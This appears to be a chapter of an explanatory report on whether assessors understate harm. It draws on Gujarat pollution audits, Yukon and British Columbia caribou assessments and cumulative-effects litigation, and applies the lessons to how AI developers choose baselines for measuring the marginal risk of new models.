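The best causal evidence on whether it matters who pays the assessor comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories with high pollution potential must submit an audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times, measures the pollution in the factory's air and water emissions, and reports the readings to the state regulator.

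The High Court of Gujarat set up this system in 1996 with some safeguards. Auditors must recertify every two years, can audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and can lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a randomised trial. Working with the regulator, they took the 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and used a new system for a random 233 of them in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

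- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not shop around for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

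Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, with most of the readings just below it. In the repeat readings, 59% were over the limit.

The new system removed most of the false reports. These approximate figures cover all the air and water pollutants in the comparison:

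| System | Readings within the limit, by repeat measurement | Readings within the limit, by auditor's report | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Factory chooses and pays the auditor | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| Random assignment, central pay and checks | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

The gap fell by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories in the new system, so the improvement didn't come simply from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

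Skimped audits and false reports seem to have gone together. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often didn't take all the samples.

The factories under the new system then reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower than that of factories under the old system. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, at the factories that polluted most.

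The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70% of its actions against factories at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those against factories only slightly above it. A factory just over the limit therefore risked little if an auditor reported its readings accurately.

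### From smoke readings to caribou forecasts

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of who pays the auditors. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at factories under the old system after somebody had recently checked their work, even though those factories still paid them. Having someone independent pay the auditors, without checking their work, might have achieved much less.

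Checking is the hardest part to copy in an impact assessment. An engineer can measure the same chimney's emissions again ten days later, but if a company predicts that its mine will reduce the herd by 8 caribou, nobody can test that prediction until the mine has operated for years.

The Gujarat auditors also had few choices. They measured a fixed list of pollutants at set places in the factory, so they couldn't enlarge a study area or leave out neighbouring projects. An assessor who wants a low figure for caribou can often get one by choosing a defensible boundary, without inventing any data. We can't assume that the incentive is equally strong in cumulative assessments, but nothing in the trial suggests that it disappears.

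Each audit covered a single factory, so even if every reading had been correct, no auditor would have reported how much waste all the factories together put into a river. The trial is therefore good evidence that incentives can lead a report's author to understate an individual contribution, but it did not test whether they also lead the author to omit the total.

Duflo and colleagues themselves compare the audits with India's national system of impact assessment. They quote a former environment minister's complaint that "the person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report". Hiring a consultant doesn't necessarily solve this, because a consultant who hopes for more work from the same mining company is in much the same position as the auditors under the old system. (Outside evaluators of AI developers can face a similar conflict.)

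### An independent board in the Yukon

In the Yukon, somebody other than the company writes the assessment. Usually, the company submits a proposal and answers requests for more detail, and then one of the assessment board's six regional offices writes an evaluation with a recommendation (Baranik, 2026, *Yukon Development Assessment Process*).

*YESAB at 20* (Bretzlaff, 2025) describes the board as neutral and independent. Bretzlaff is the board's executive director and has reason to describe it that way, but the way members are appointed supports the description. The territorial government, the federal government and the Council of Yukon First Nations nominate the members, and mining companies nominate none of them.

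Yet this board produced the Fyre Lake map, which left out an operating mine and several exploration projects in the caribou's habitat, even though the board had no mine of its own to get approved. It could have found much of the missing activity in the territory's public records, without access to confidential plans.

The law does not explain the omission either. The Government of Canada's *Yukon Environmental and Socio-economic Assessment Act* (2015) requires the board (YESAB) to consider the significance of cumulative effects, including those of other proposals it has received and of activities that are likely to go ahead. In a bulletin, YESAB (2020) adopted a narrower approach, concluding that the Act lets it base recommendations only on the significance of a project's own effects, with cumulative effects as context. But the Fyre Lake assessment predates that bulletin by more than five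 years, when the board still made a separate finding on cumulative effects.

That leaves more ordinary causes, such as a lack of time or the habit of starting from the project and looking outwards. According to Bretzlaff, the board has made more than 3,700 recommendations in about twenty years, on everything from laneway extensions to large mines. That is around 185 a year, and an office with that workload will probably begin with what the company sends.

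The board also depended on companies for protective measures. Cameron and Doyle counted 1,053 measures to protect caribou in the exploration projects that the board considered significant but manageable, and the companies had written 57% of them. The board lacked current habitat data for most of the herds. An independent assessor who works from a company's proposal and a 25-year-old survey can repeat the errors in both.

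The two full mines in the study come closest to a direct comparison, because the company and the board each assessed the same project. Both times, the board found more harm than the company had. But they disagreed about each mine's own effects, mainly on calving habitat, not about the total harm from everyone's activities. Two cases is also a very small sample, and independent assessors don't always agree. When the board reconsidered the Kudz Ze Kayah mine in 2021, half the members who voted thought mitigation could not deal with the harm to caribou.

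The board considered Fyre Lake again in the same year, when a different company applied to explore there. This time it asked Fiona Schmiegelow, a wildlife biologist and landscape ecologist, to evaluate the company's surveys, the government's caribou data and the evidence from Kaska organisations. The board pointed to the number of other proposed and permitted activities in the herd's range, found that the harm was significant and could not be mitigated, and recommended against the project. The company withdrew its application before the government decided, and has since applied again.

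The board was equally independent both times, and by 2021 it took a narrower view of its powers over cumulative effects. Better evidence and an expert to interpret it seem more likely to explain the change, although the applications also differed and concern about the herd had grown.

The Yukon record shows that independence alone doesn't ensure that an assessment includes nearby activity. Independence may still make a difference, but the record can't settle that because nobody knows what the companies would have written about the same exploration sites. Cameron and Doyle report that the board frequently left out known activity nearby, but they redraw the map only for Fyre Lake.

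### What independence can correct

Independence most directly reduces the assessor's interest in getting the project approved. An assessor whose pay and future work don't depend on the company has less reason to shade a prediction or skip an awkward survey. The Gujarat results suggest that this could make a large difference where someone can check the assessor's findings. But if the company still supplies the data, its interest in approval can affect the result before the assessor sees anything.

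An independent assessor has no profit motive to choose a study area that makes the harm look small, but must still choose one. The Yukon board calculated a tiny site's area as a share of a huge zone, even though it had no profit to gain from the result. It also often didn't use its power to combine applications that companies had split.

A degraded baseline is mostly a problem of records and rules, which an independent biologist would also have to work with. It would help to have a limit on how much disturbance a herd can tolerate. According to Cameron and Doyle, the Yukon government has never set one for caribou, so the board has to judge each project's significance without it.

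A public board can find out about other projects more easily than a company can, because rival companies all send it their proposals. They may also be more willing to share confidential plans with a board than with a competitor. But this helps only if the board considers the proposals together, and it can't obtain plans that nobody has made yet. YESAB warns that project assessment "cannot fully account for cumulative effects, nor was it designed to do so". YESAB has some interest in lowering expectations of its own work, but unlike a developer, it isn't trying to get a mine approved.

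Being independent doesn't give an assessor power over the other companies. The Yukon board can't even refuse the project it is assessing, because it only makes recommendations. During the period Cameron and Doyle studied, the Yukon government approved every mining and exploration project on which it issued a decision, including the road at Macmillan Pass that the board had advised it to reject.

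## Did more harm follow than the assessments predicted?

A government's approval of every mine doesn't by itself show whether the reports understated the harm, because the government may have received accurate reports and decided that the jobs were worth it.

The most direct test is to compare the harm after a project opens with the harm its assessment predicted. Few people have done this. A weaker test is to look for many assessments that found insignificant effects on a valued component while it was declining. Most of the evidence about caribou is of this weaker kind.

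### Checking old predictions

In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) tried to check 865 predictions about 28 British projects by visiting the sites, interviewing people and reading documents. They could test only 488 of the predictions. They judged 383 of those (79%) accurate or nearly accurate, and the other 105 inaccurate.

Nearly four in five of the testable predictions were about right, and at most 105 were underestimates. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, published by EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, describes the results of the few existing studies as mixed, with overprediction and underprediction both common. These audits don't support a claim that developers nearly always underestimate their projects' effects.

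However, Wood and his co-authors could not test 377 of the 865 predictions, or 44%. The share of all predictions that were accurate could therefore be anywhere from 44%, if all the untested ones were wrong, to 88%, if they were all right. It is hard to prove a company wrong when it predicts a "minor" effect on wildlife without giving a number or a date.

Audits of this kind also check each project's predictions separately, so they can't reveal a total that every report left out.

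Predictions about wildlife are especially hard to check. Suppose the copper mine opens and the herd falls from 400 to 340 over ten years. The company predicted that its mine would reduce the herd by 8. It may have been right, with logging, wolves and hard winters accounting for the other 52, or the mine may have reduced the herd by 50. To find out, somebody would have to compare the herd with similar herds that had no new mine, or collar the animals and measure how much land near the pit they abandon.

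People may not agree on a herd's size. Cameron and Doyle report that surveys of the Finlayson herd in the Yukon found just under 6,000 caribou in 1990, 2,712 in 2017 and 3,359 in 2022. The Yukon government carried out the latest survey with BMC Minerals, the company behind the Kudz Ze Kayah mine, and both say the herd is probably stable or growing. Liard First Nation disputes this, objecting that the survey's timing differed from that of earlier surveys and that the count included areas previously assigned to another herd.

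The Yukon's assessment board has asked the government for studies that could separate the causes of harm. In 2019, it recommended a study of whether traffic on the road to the Silver Hart property would increase hunting of moose and caribou. The government refused because it already surveyed wildlife and required hunters to report what they killed. Those surveys and reports might show that a herd was shrinking, but not necessarily how much the road had contributed.

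### Sixty-five assessments of projects in caribou country

Collard and colleagues used the weaker test. Neither the federal nor the British Columbian registry allowed a search by species, so they downloaded the documents for every assessment in both and looked for mentions of caribou in English or French. They found 35 federal and 79 provincial assessments. They then removed projects that companies had withdrawn, reviews still in progress, and assessments that mentioned caribou without discussing possible effects on them.

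The remaining 65 assessments, 29 federal and 36 provincial, led to decisions between 1995 and 2017. In each case, someone had at least initially predicted significant harm to caribou.

Governments approved 64 of the 65 projects. They rejected Kemess North, a gold and copper mine in British Columbia, in 2008 because of concerns about water quality. The mine's developer had estimated a 7% loss of caribou in the project area, and the review panel did not expect significant effects on the region's herds.

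All but five of the assessments promised mitigation for caribou, such as wildlife crossings, quieter equipment or a pause in construction during calving. In eight cases, officials concluded that significant harm would remain despite mitigation, but governments approved the projects for their economic benefits. In the other 56 approvals, the authorities apparently accepted that the remaining harm would be insignificant, usually because of the promised mitigation.

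Many caribou populations declined over roughly the same period. Collard and colleagues cite research showing that 28 of Canada's 57 caribou populations were declining, including 20 of 25 subpopulations of mountain caribou in the west. The southern mountain caribou, most of which live in British Columbia, declined by 46% over three generations.

Collard and colleagues did not compare each prediction with what later happened to the herd, so their study does not show that the 56 findings of insignificance were wrong. Companies may never have built some of the projects, and part of the decline probably came before the later projects.

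Forestry, oil and gas, and mining also harmed the caribou, because they destroy old forest and the animals are much easier prey in the altered landscape. Much of this clearing is for logging, wells and seismic lines that never go through a full assessment. Thousands of these smaller works may have done most of the damage, with little coming from any single approved project.

Collard and colleagues found little evidence that the assessments covered cumulative effects, although caribou are a well-known threatened species. Even if the assessments were right about each project's own effect, the authorities would not have learned the total from most of them.

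### Models that nobody checked

Assessors usually predict harm to animals by estimating harm to their habitat. They use a model to score each piece of land by how well it suits a species, then estimate how much suitable land the project would ruin. They can validate the model by checking whether the animals use the high-scoring land, or by comparing the results with those of a separate statistical method.

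Campbell, Kopach, Komers and Ford studied 30 assessments that companies filed for oil sands projects in Alberta between 2004 and 2017. According to Global News' *‘Making this up:’ Study says oilsands assessments marred by weak science*, assessors had independently verified only 33 of the 316 habitat models used in these assessments. The assessments that used verification were about twice as likely to predict serious, lasting harm.

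This suggests that companies' assessments would report more harm if someone checked their models, but it doesn't prove it. Companies chose whether to check their models, whereas the Gujarat researchers assigned factories to the new audit system at random. A company that checks its model may also be more careful in other ways, or its project may be on better habitat. Ford said there was too much variation and too little checking to tell which assessments were more accurate.

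The variation also makes it difficult to work out the total harm. The 30 assessments covered 35 species, but only moose appeared in all of them, and only ten species appeared in more than half. A total for any species except moose would therefore be missing figures from at least one assessment. The models also gave different results 82% of the time, so even the figures for moose may not be comparable.

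### Does mitigation work?

A prediction of insignificant harm often depends on how well mitigation will work. Suppose the herd would lose 40 caribou to the copper mine without mitigation, and the company expects its measures to prevent 80% of that loss.

| Share of the loss that mitigation prevents | Caribou lost |
|---:|---:|
| 80%, as the company expects | 8 |
| 60% | 16 |
| 40% | 24 |
| 0% | 40 |

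If the measures prevent 60% of the loss instead of 80%, the mine does twice as much harm as the company predicted, even if the company estimated everything else correctly. This kind of error can also keep a valued component, such as the trout, out of the cumulative analysis.

Collard and colleagues found almost no peer-reviewed research on how well these measures protect caribou, and none that tested the claims companies made in their assessments. They cite a 2017 review by Mark Hebblewhite, who concluded that no mitigation had stopped the decline of Alberta's boreal caribou, despite seasonal restrictions and temporary road closures. The herds might have declined faster without those measures.

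Companies often promise reclamation, which means restoring the land when they have finished with it. According to NiCHE's *The Impact Assessment as Archive* (2026), a commentary by environmental historians, consultants reporting on the oil sands usually argue that reclamation and natural recovery will leave no significant impacts on the environment, and therefore none on Indigenous rights.

Approval of the Yukon exploration projects relied heavily on untested mitigation measures. The board found significant effects on caribou in 69 projects, but recommended approving 66 of them because it judged that mitigation could deal with the harm. It attached an average of 16 measures to each.

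Some of the measures committed companies to very little. At the Hyland property, for example, the commitment was that "every effort shall be made to avoid disturbing wildlife". Thirty-four percent of all the measures called for plans, rules for employees or records of caribou sightings, which didn't directly reduce harm. A monitoring plan protects caribou only if somebody has to act on the results.

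The board had many times accepted assumptions that mitigation measures would work. When it recommended against exploration at Fyre Lake in 2021, it acknowledged that "the effectiveness of mitigation measures, although assumed, is unknown".

The Yukon government sometimes weakened the measures further. In 2008, the board recommended a ban on helicopter flights over part of the Fairweather property until after 15 June, because the Tay River herd calved there. The government added "where possible". If more caribou died as a result, the assessment's prediction would look too low, but it was based on protection that the government had partly removed.

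### The combined effect of many approvals

In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), the Supreme Court of British Columbia considered the combined harm from decades of approvals. The Blueberry River First Nations, whose territory is in the province's northeast, argued that wells, logging, roads, dams and farms together had left them unable to hunt, fish and trap as Treaty 8 had promised. They did not challenge any single project.

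By 2016, 73% of the area covered by their claim was within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance, and by 2018, 85% was. These figures include land near a disturbance as well as the land that companies cleared. For example, parallel seismic lines 5 metres wide and 500 metres apart clear only 1% of the land but put all of it within 250 metres of a line. The figures are useful because animals and hunters may avoid much more land than companies clear, but they don't measure how much harm each line does.

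Justice Burke also found that caribou had declined, that some populations were at risk of disappearing from the area, and that human disturbance was a significant cause. Moose had declined in the central part of the territory, probably because of habitat disturbance. Marten and fisher, two smaller fur-bearing animals, had declined too, probably because of forestry.

The province argued that members of the First Nations still hunted, and that some hunted less because of paid work and a lack of interest among young people. Burke rejected this. People in the community had combined jobs with hunting since at least the late 1970s, and they now had to travel further to find animals and undisturbed land.

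She attributed much of the problem to how the province divided its decisions. An oil or gas company first needed a tenure, a right to the resource underground, from the energy ministry. It then needed a permit from the Oil and Gas Commission for work on the surface. The ministry largely left treaty rights to the commission, but the commission's witnesses said they had no power to limit development to protect those rights from cumulative effects. They also saw the ministry's grant of a tenure as a sign that the government wanted the area considered for development, but the ministry's decision-maker seemed unaware of this.

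The commission had a tool for tracking cumulative disturbance, but if disturbance exceeded one of the tool's limits, the only consequence was more reporting. The commission had never refused a permit because of cumulative impacts on the First Nations' treaty rights.

Burke concluded that the province had breached the treaty by allowing extensive development without assessing its cumulative impacts. The court ordered the province to negotiate with the First Nations over how to manage those impacts (Hamilton and Ettinger, 2021, *Blueberry River First Nation and the Piecemeal Infringement of Treaty 8*).

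*Yahey* is strong evidence that a series of separate approvals can cause severe harm for which no agency takes responsibility. It is much weaker evidence about developers' assessments, because the case mainly concerned provincial permits for wells, seismic lines and logging. Much of the harm could have built up even if every full impact statement in the region had been accurate.

### The assessment or the decision?

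Sometimes the assessment predicts the harm and the government decides to accept that harm. The Murray River coal mine in British Columbia is one of eight such cases in Collard and colleagues' sample. Its impact statement predicted significant harm to the endangered Quintette caribou herd from habitat loss, noise and vehicle collisions. The federal environment minister agreed that significant harm was likely even with mitigation, but the cabinet decided it was "justified in the circumstances", citing jobs, tax revenue and other economic benefits.

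The cabinet already knew that the harm would be significant when it approved the mine, though a better caribou study might have changed the numbers. People can disagree with that choice without blaming the assessment.

Ministers may also receive poor information about the benefits. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compared the predicted and actual economic benefits of coal mines in British Columbia, and found that the benefits generally came later and were smaller than predicted. If a minister approves significant harm in exchange for benefits that don't arrive, the trade is worse than it looked, even if the prediction of harm was accurate.

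With the other 56 approvals, it is harder to separate errors in the assessment from failures in the decision. These approvals depended on findings that the harm would not be significant, so if it turned out to be significant, the assessments were wrong. But the authorities accepted those findings with little evidence that the mitigation would work, and often did little to check afterwards. In 2011, British Columbia's auditor general found that the province's oversight of approved projects was not sufficient to ensure that companies avoided or mitigated significant harm.

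UBC Science's *New environmental assessment law is an opportunity to put public trust back* describes a study of ten major assessments in British Columbia in which environmental effects often exceeded thresholds, yet the projects went ahead. The researchers suggested this might be because developers hire their own consultants. But when an assessment shows that an effect exceeds a threshold, the problem is already visible in the measurements, and the remaining question is how the consultants and the government interpret it.

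More accurate assessments might not have stopped many of these projects. Governments approved the project in all eight cases where significant harm to caribou remained. One reason may be the cost of protecting caribou habitat effectively, which an estimate cited by Collard and colleagues puts at about $150 billion in lost oil and gas revenue in Alberta. They argue that governments are responsible for both promoting economic growth and protecting nature from it, and that they usually put growth first.

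Their sample probably makes assessments look less influential than they are, because it excludes projects that companies withdrew. A company that expects a bad finding may give up or redesign its mine before the government decides. In the Yukon, for example, one company withdrew its plans for Macmillan Pass after the board opposed them in 2020 because of caribou, then won approval for a smaller project without the access road.

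On this evidence, governments are mostly responsible for the eight approvals where the harm was clear, and for much of the damage in *Yahey*. In the 56 cases, the assessments may have understated the harm by relying on untested mitigation, and the authorities share responsibility because they accepted it. Nobody has checked how many of those 56 predictions were wrong.

Governments could make such failures easier to recognise by setting a limit on harm in advance. The Ross River Dena Council asked for a limit on how far the Finlayson herd could decline before the Kudz Ze Kayah mine would lose its approval. In their final decision in April 2026, the federal and Yukon governments approved the mine and called such a limit unwarranted.

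## What does an AI developer compare its own model with?

An AI developer, a company that trains and releases AI models, also assesses its own product. It usually has more freedom than a mining company because it decides for itself whether to go ahead.

Since September 2023, a number of AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies that specify which capabilities require which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy. The frameworks mostly cover severe harm, such as a model helping someone carry out a major cyberattack or make a biological weapon. To estimate how much of that harm its model would cause, a company has to compare a world that has the model to some other world.

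### What a release adds

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes absolute risk, which is the total amount of risk, from marginal risk, which is the difference in risk from a baseline.

Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt four cyberattacks a year on businesses, and 10% of the attacks succeed, each doing $5 million of damage. The expected damage is 50 × 4 × 0.1 × $5 million, or $100 million a year. If AI models raise the success rate to 14%, the expected damage rises to $140 million a year, which is the absolute risk. The marginal risk of AI is the $40 million increase.

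There is a strong case for using marginal risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, as Williams and colleagues point out, so there is little evidence from which to calculate a total. The difference a model makes is easier to measure. In an uplift study, a company gives one group of people the new model and another group only the usual resources, sets both groups the same task, and compares the results. This can reveal something about the model even if nobody knows how many criminal groups there are. *MARIA* (2025), a proposal for assessing AI systems that replace an existing process, similarly argues that when nobody can check either system against the right answers, comparing the two is more practical than calculating the absolute risk of each.

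The difference in harm with and without the model also measures the effect of the company's decision. If a model only repeats what people can find in any library, withholding it protects nobody and deprives users of its benefits. A company that looks only at total harm might even withhold a model that could reduce it. When a careless rival has already made the world more dangerous, the total is high, but a well-guarded model could reduce the harm by attracting the rival's users.

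Older industries use marginal risk too. Williams and colleagues mention nuclear energy and a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also generally favours measuring marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. The argument is weaker for dangers that AI creates, such as AI systems escaping human control, because there is no earlier level of risk to subtract. The paper adds that the increase should not be expressed as a percentage, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. In Hanford, the power plant's pollution also looked smaller as a percentage of the total when the air was dirtier.

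A company can report both measures, using a method that Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They first estimate the four numbers in the cyberattack example (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) for attackers who use little or no AI. Then they estimate how much AI changes each number and combine the results into a total, such as the probability that yearly damage exceeds a certain sum.

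The method depends on expert judgement because there is very little data on harm traceable to AI. Murray and colleagues give each estimate as a range, and they don't claim the method works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market. Their total is therefore much less certain than a count of caribou, but decision-makers can see from it the whole amount of harm.

### Four possible baselines

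Marginal risk has no fixed value until somebody chooses the baseline. Williams and colleagues list several possibilities, including these four:

| Baseline | What counts as the model's effect | What can move the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | Whatever the model does better than people can | Changes in human skill, usually slow |
| The world of 2023 | Everything that has become possible since then with the help of AI | Nothing |
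| The company's previous model | The improvement since the last version | The company's own releases |
| A competitor's model | Whatever the competitor does not already offer | Other companies' releases |

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available.

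A company that says it uses a post-AI baseline still has to choose which models the baseline includes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* asks whether it should include the company's own earlier models or only those of its competitors. If its own models count, a company can make its next release look safer by releasing a slightly weaker model first. The paper also asks whether to count models that competitors are expected to release. Counting them could lead each company to behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

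### Six releases

Suppose the $100 million in the cyberattack example is the damage in 2023, before modern AI models, and existing models have since raised it to $140 million. A company now wants to release a model that would raise it to $146 million. Its policy is to add safeguards if a model's marginal risk exceeds $10 million.

The marginal risk is $46 million against the pre-AI baseline, so the company has to add safeguards. If the company uses the post-AI baseline instead, the marginal risk is $6 million and it can release the model as it is, even though the model and its effect on the criminals are the same.

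The existing models may each have passed the same test. Suppose the new model is the sixth release, and five companies with the same $10 million limit released the others:

| Release | Yearly damage afterwards | Increase since 2023 | Increase over existing models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1st | $108 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| 2nd | $117 million | $17 million | $9 million |
| 3rd | $125 million | $25 million | $8 million |
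| 4th | $134 million | $34 million | $9 million |
| 5th | $140 million | $40 million | $6 million |
| 6th | $146 million | $46 million | $6 million |

All six models pass when compared with the post-AI baseline, although together they raise the damage by almost half. Only the first passes when compared with the pre-AI baseline. The companies are in the same position as the twenty developers who each removed 4% of a forest, except that here other companies' new products shift the baseline.

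The figures in the last column are correct and add up to the true increase of $46 million, but no company has to calculate that total.

The pre-AI figures add up to $170 million, far more than the actual increase, because a pre-AI baseline treats every model as though it were the first. It would also attribute $40 million in harm to an exact copy of the fifth model, although releasing the copy might do no further harm. A pre-AI baseline is therefore useful for measuring how far risk has risen, but it can greatly exaggerate how much harm one company could prevent by withholding its model.

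The 2023 baseline also becomes less accurate over time. If better security would have cut the damage to $90 million without AI, then AI is responsible for $56 million of the $146 million. If crime would have raised the damage to $120 million anyway, AI is responsible for only $26 million. The most informative comparison is with today's world without AI models, but somebody has to estimate what that world would be like.

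### What the companies' policies specify

Chen and Alaga reviewed AI developers' safety frameworks and found that they don't consistently specify a baseline. They warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They want companies to state their baseline and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes too high. A review of policies can't show which baseline a company used for a particular release, but if a policy doesn't name one, outsiders may be unable to tell what a finding of low marginal risk means.

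The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members in 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the same danger in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It calls the problem "risk creep", in which several models may each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a great deal. An irresponsible company could also raise the baseline for everybody. In the cyberattack example, one careless release could increase the damage from $100 million to $140 million in a single step, and more careful companies could then pass the test with models almost as dangerous.

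The Forum cites no actual case of risk creep. But its members have an interest in staying free to use post-AI baselines, so its warning is more credible than the same warning from a critic would be.

It also objects to fixed baselines. A company that keeps to 2023 standards could fall behind less careful competitors, and might not be able to sustain them unless the whole industry or several governments adopted them. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The Forum left the question open and suggested that companies harmonise their practices.

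Its members' practices differed in June 2025. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before counting the effect of safeguards. Microsoft measured what a model added to currently available tools and information, including models that anyone could download. Amazon looked for a "material 'uplift'" beyond other publicly available research or existing tools, which might include other models. The sixth model in the example could therefore count as a $46 million risk at one company and a $6 million risk at another. (Some frameworks also let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor's are weaker, a separate use of the comparison that the next section examines.)

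*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies tend to assess each type of risk separately and often don't explain how to combine the assessments. This gap exists within a single company's assessment, before anyone tries to add up the risks from several companies' models.

### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

In February 2025, Meta (2025) published a framework with an unusually demanding definition of a dangerous model. It described catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread damage from automated fraud, and scenarios that could lead to them. A model reached the highest risk level, "critical", if it would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios, meaning that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Meta would stop developing such a model if it could not reduce the risk.

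If read literally, this test fails when two models can do the same thing, for the same reason as with the three polluting plants. If either model would be enough to carry out a large fraud, neither uniquely enables it, so neither is critical under the test.

Under the framework, Meta would also not release a model that gave "significant uplift" towards a scenario, even if the model did not make the scenario possible, until Meta had reduced the risk. But it defined an uplift study as one that compared people who had the model with people who had textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If an equally capable model was already available, this comparison could also show almost no difference.

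In April 2026, Meta replaced the main test in version 2 of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, meaning that it would be a material factor in the outcome. Both models in the fraud example could be material factors, so the existence of one no longer excuses the other. Meta kept "uniquely enable" only as one of two ways for a model to reach the critical level.

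The company also changed which outcomes the framework covers. In 2025, an outcome had to be "net new", meaning nobody could achieve it with existing tools and resources. The Frontier Model Forum understood those tools to include other companies' advanced models. In the new version, the outcome must be impossible with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so the baseline doesn't shift when a competitor releases a model.

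The change is incomplete because Meta kept the old definition of an uplift study, which includes existing AI models in the comparison group. Meta could therefore use a pre-AI baseline to decide which outcomes matter, but measure its model's contribution to them against a baseline that already includes AI. It also promises to publish results for comparable models alongside its own, which could help outsiders notice if the whole group is becoming more dangerous.

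Meta also softened the consequences of reaching the upper levels. It changed the label for the critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the label for the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". More models may now reach these levels, but Meta can proceed with any of them if it shows that its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

### Models that anyone can download

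The choice of baseline matters most for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run the model and remove its safeguards. The company can't take the weights back, so an open release stays in the baseline permanently. If a company withdraws a closed model, the baseline may fall again.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue against using existing models as the baseline for open releases in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley. In their view, the assessment of the sixth model in the example should count the full $46 million, even if the fifth is already on thousands of computers.

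Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, take a different approach. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models itself. They argue that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. They therefore scale the checks to how the model compares with the best closed models:

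| Open model's capability | Recommended checks |
|---|---|
| Above the best closed models | The most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring |
| About equal to them | Standardised tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below them | Simplified tests and self-governance by the community and industry |

This saves effort where a release is likely to change little. But the level that counts as "well below" rises over time. Suppose the best open model always matches the closed model from two releases earlier. The open model has then raised the damage since 2023 by $8 million when the third closed model in the example appears, and by $34 million when the sixth appears. If a gap of two releases counts as well below, the open model qualifies for the lightest checks both times.

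A closed model is an odd comparison for an open one, because the closed model's owner can block requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. An open model with the same capabilities may let criminals do things that the closed model's owner would stop.

Tse and colleagues deal with part of this. They recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and testing what skilled people could do with it after modifying it. They keep some "red lines", unacceptable outcomes that don't depend on what competitors offer. They acknowledge that small increases can compound over successive releases, and ask companies to review periodically whether the total has changed what they should release. However, they don't say how large a cumulative increase should trigger a stricter threshold.

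Under Raman and colleagues' approach, a company might withhold a useful model that would do almost no additional harm. If companies instead compared their models only with existing ones, they could release a long series of models that each added almost no harm, until the total harm was high and there was no way to reverse it.

When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it compared them with o3, its own closed model, and with open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level for biological and cyber risks, and it reported that gpt-oss was less capable than o3 in these areas. It concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but did not substantially advance them.

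The comparison with o3 does more to limit gradual increases in risk, because it ties the new model to a threshold that doesn't rise when competitors release new models. The comparison with other open models estimates what the release itself changes. But once gpt-oss was available, the next company could include it in the baseline for its own open model.

### Baselines in California and Europe

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models enacted in September 2025, implies a baseline for comparison in its definition of "catastrophic risk". The definition excludes risk from information that a model provides if the public can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model that people can adapt to many tasks). An AI developer can therefore leave out the risk from instructions that are also in a textbook, but not if the only other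 source is a competitor's chatbot.

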